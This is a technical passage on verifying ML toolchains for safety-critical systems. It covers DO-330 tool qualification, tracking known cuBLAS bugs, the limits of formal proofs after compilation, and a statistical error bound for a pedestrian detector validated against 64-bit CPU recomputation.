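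Fixing the versions prevents new bugs from entering unnoticed and gives the team time to look up the old ones. DO-330 requires an analysis of a tool's known problems at every qualification level. For cuBLAS, this means comparing each published bug with the shapes, number formats and GPUs the model uses. The team may also have to record which algorithms cuBLAS selected, since many of the wrong-result bugs affected only one algorithm.

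A proof from a tool like TrainVerify or Scalify can cover every input, including ones a test set would miss, but it doesn't cover any changes a compiler later makes to the program.

These checks let a team make a specific claim about one run. Suppose the team runs the compiled pedestrian detector on 200,000 recorded images, on the car's own computer, and recomputes every result in 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU. If every difference is within the tolerance, the team can claim that this build gave the intended outputs for those images. If the images are also independent and typical of real driving, the 95% upper bound on the rate of errors beyond the tolerance is about one in 67,000. Consecutive video frames would support a much weaker bound because they are similar to each other.
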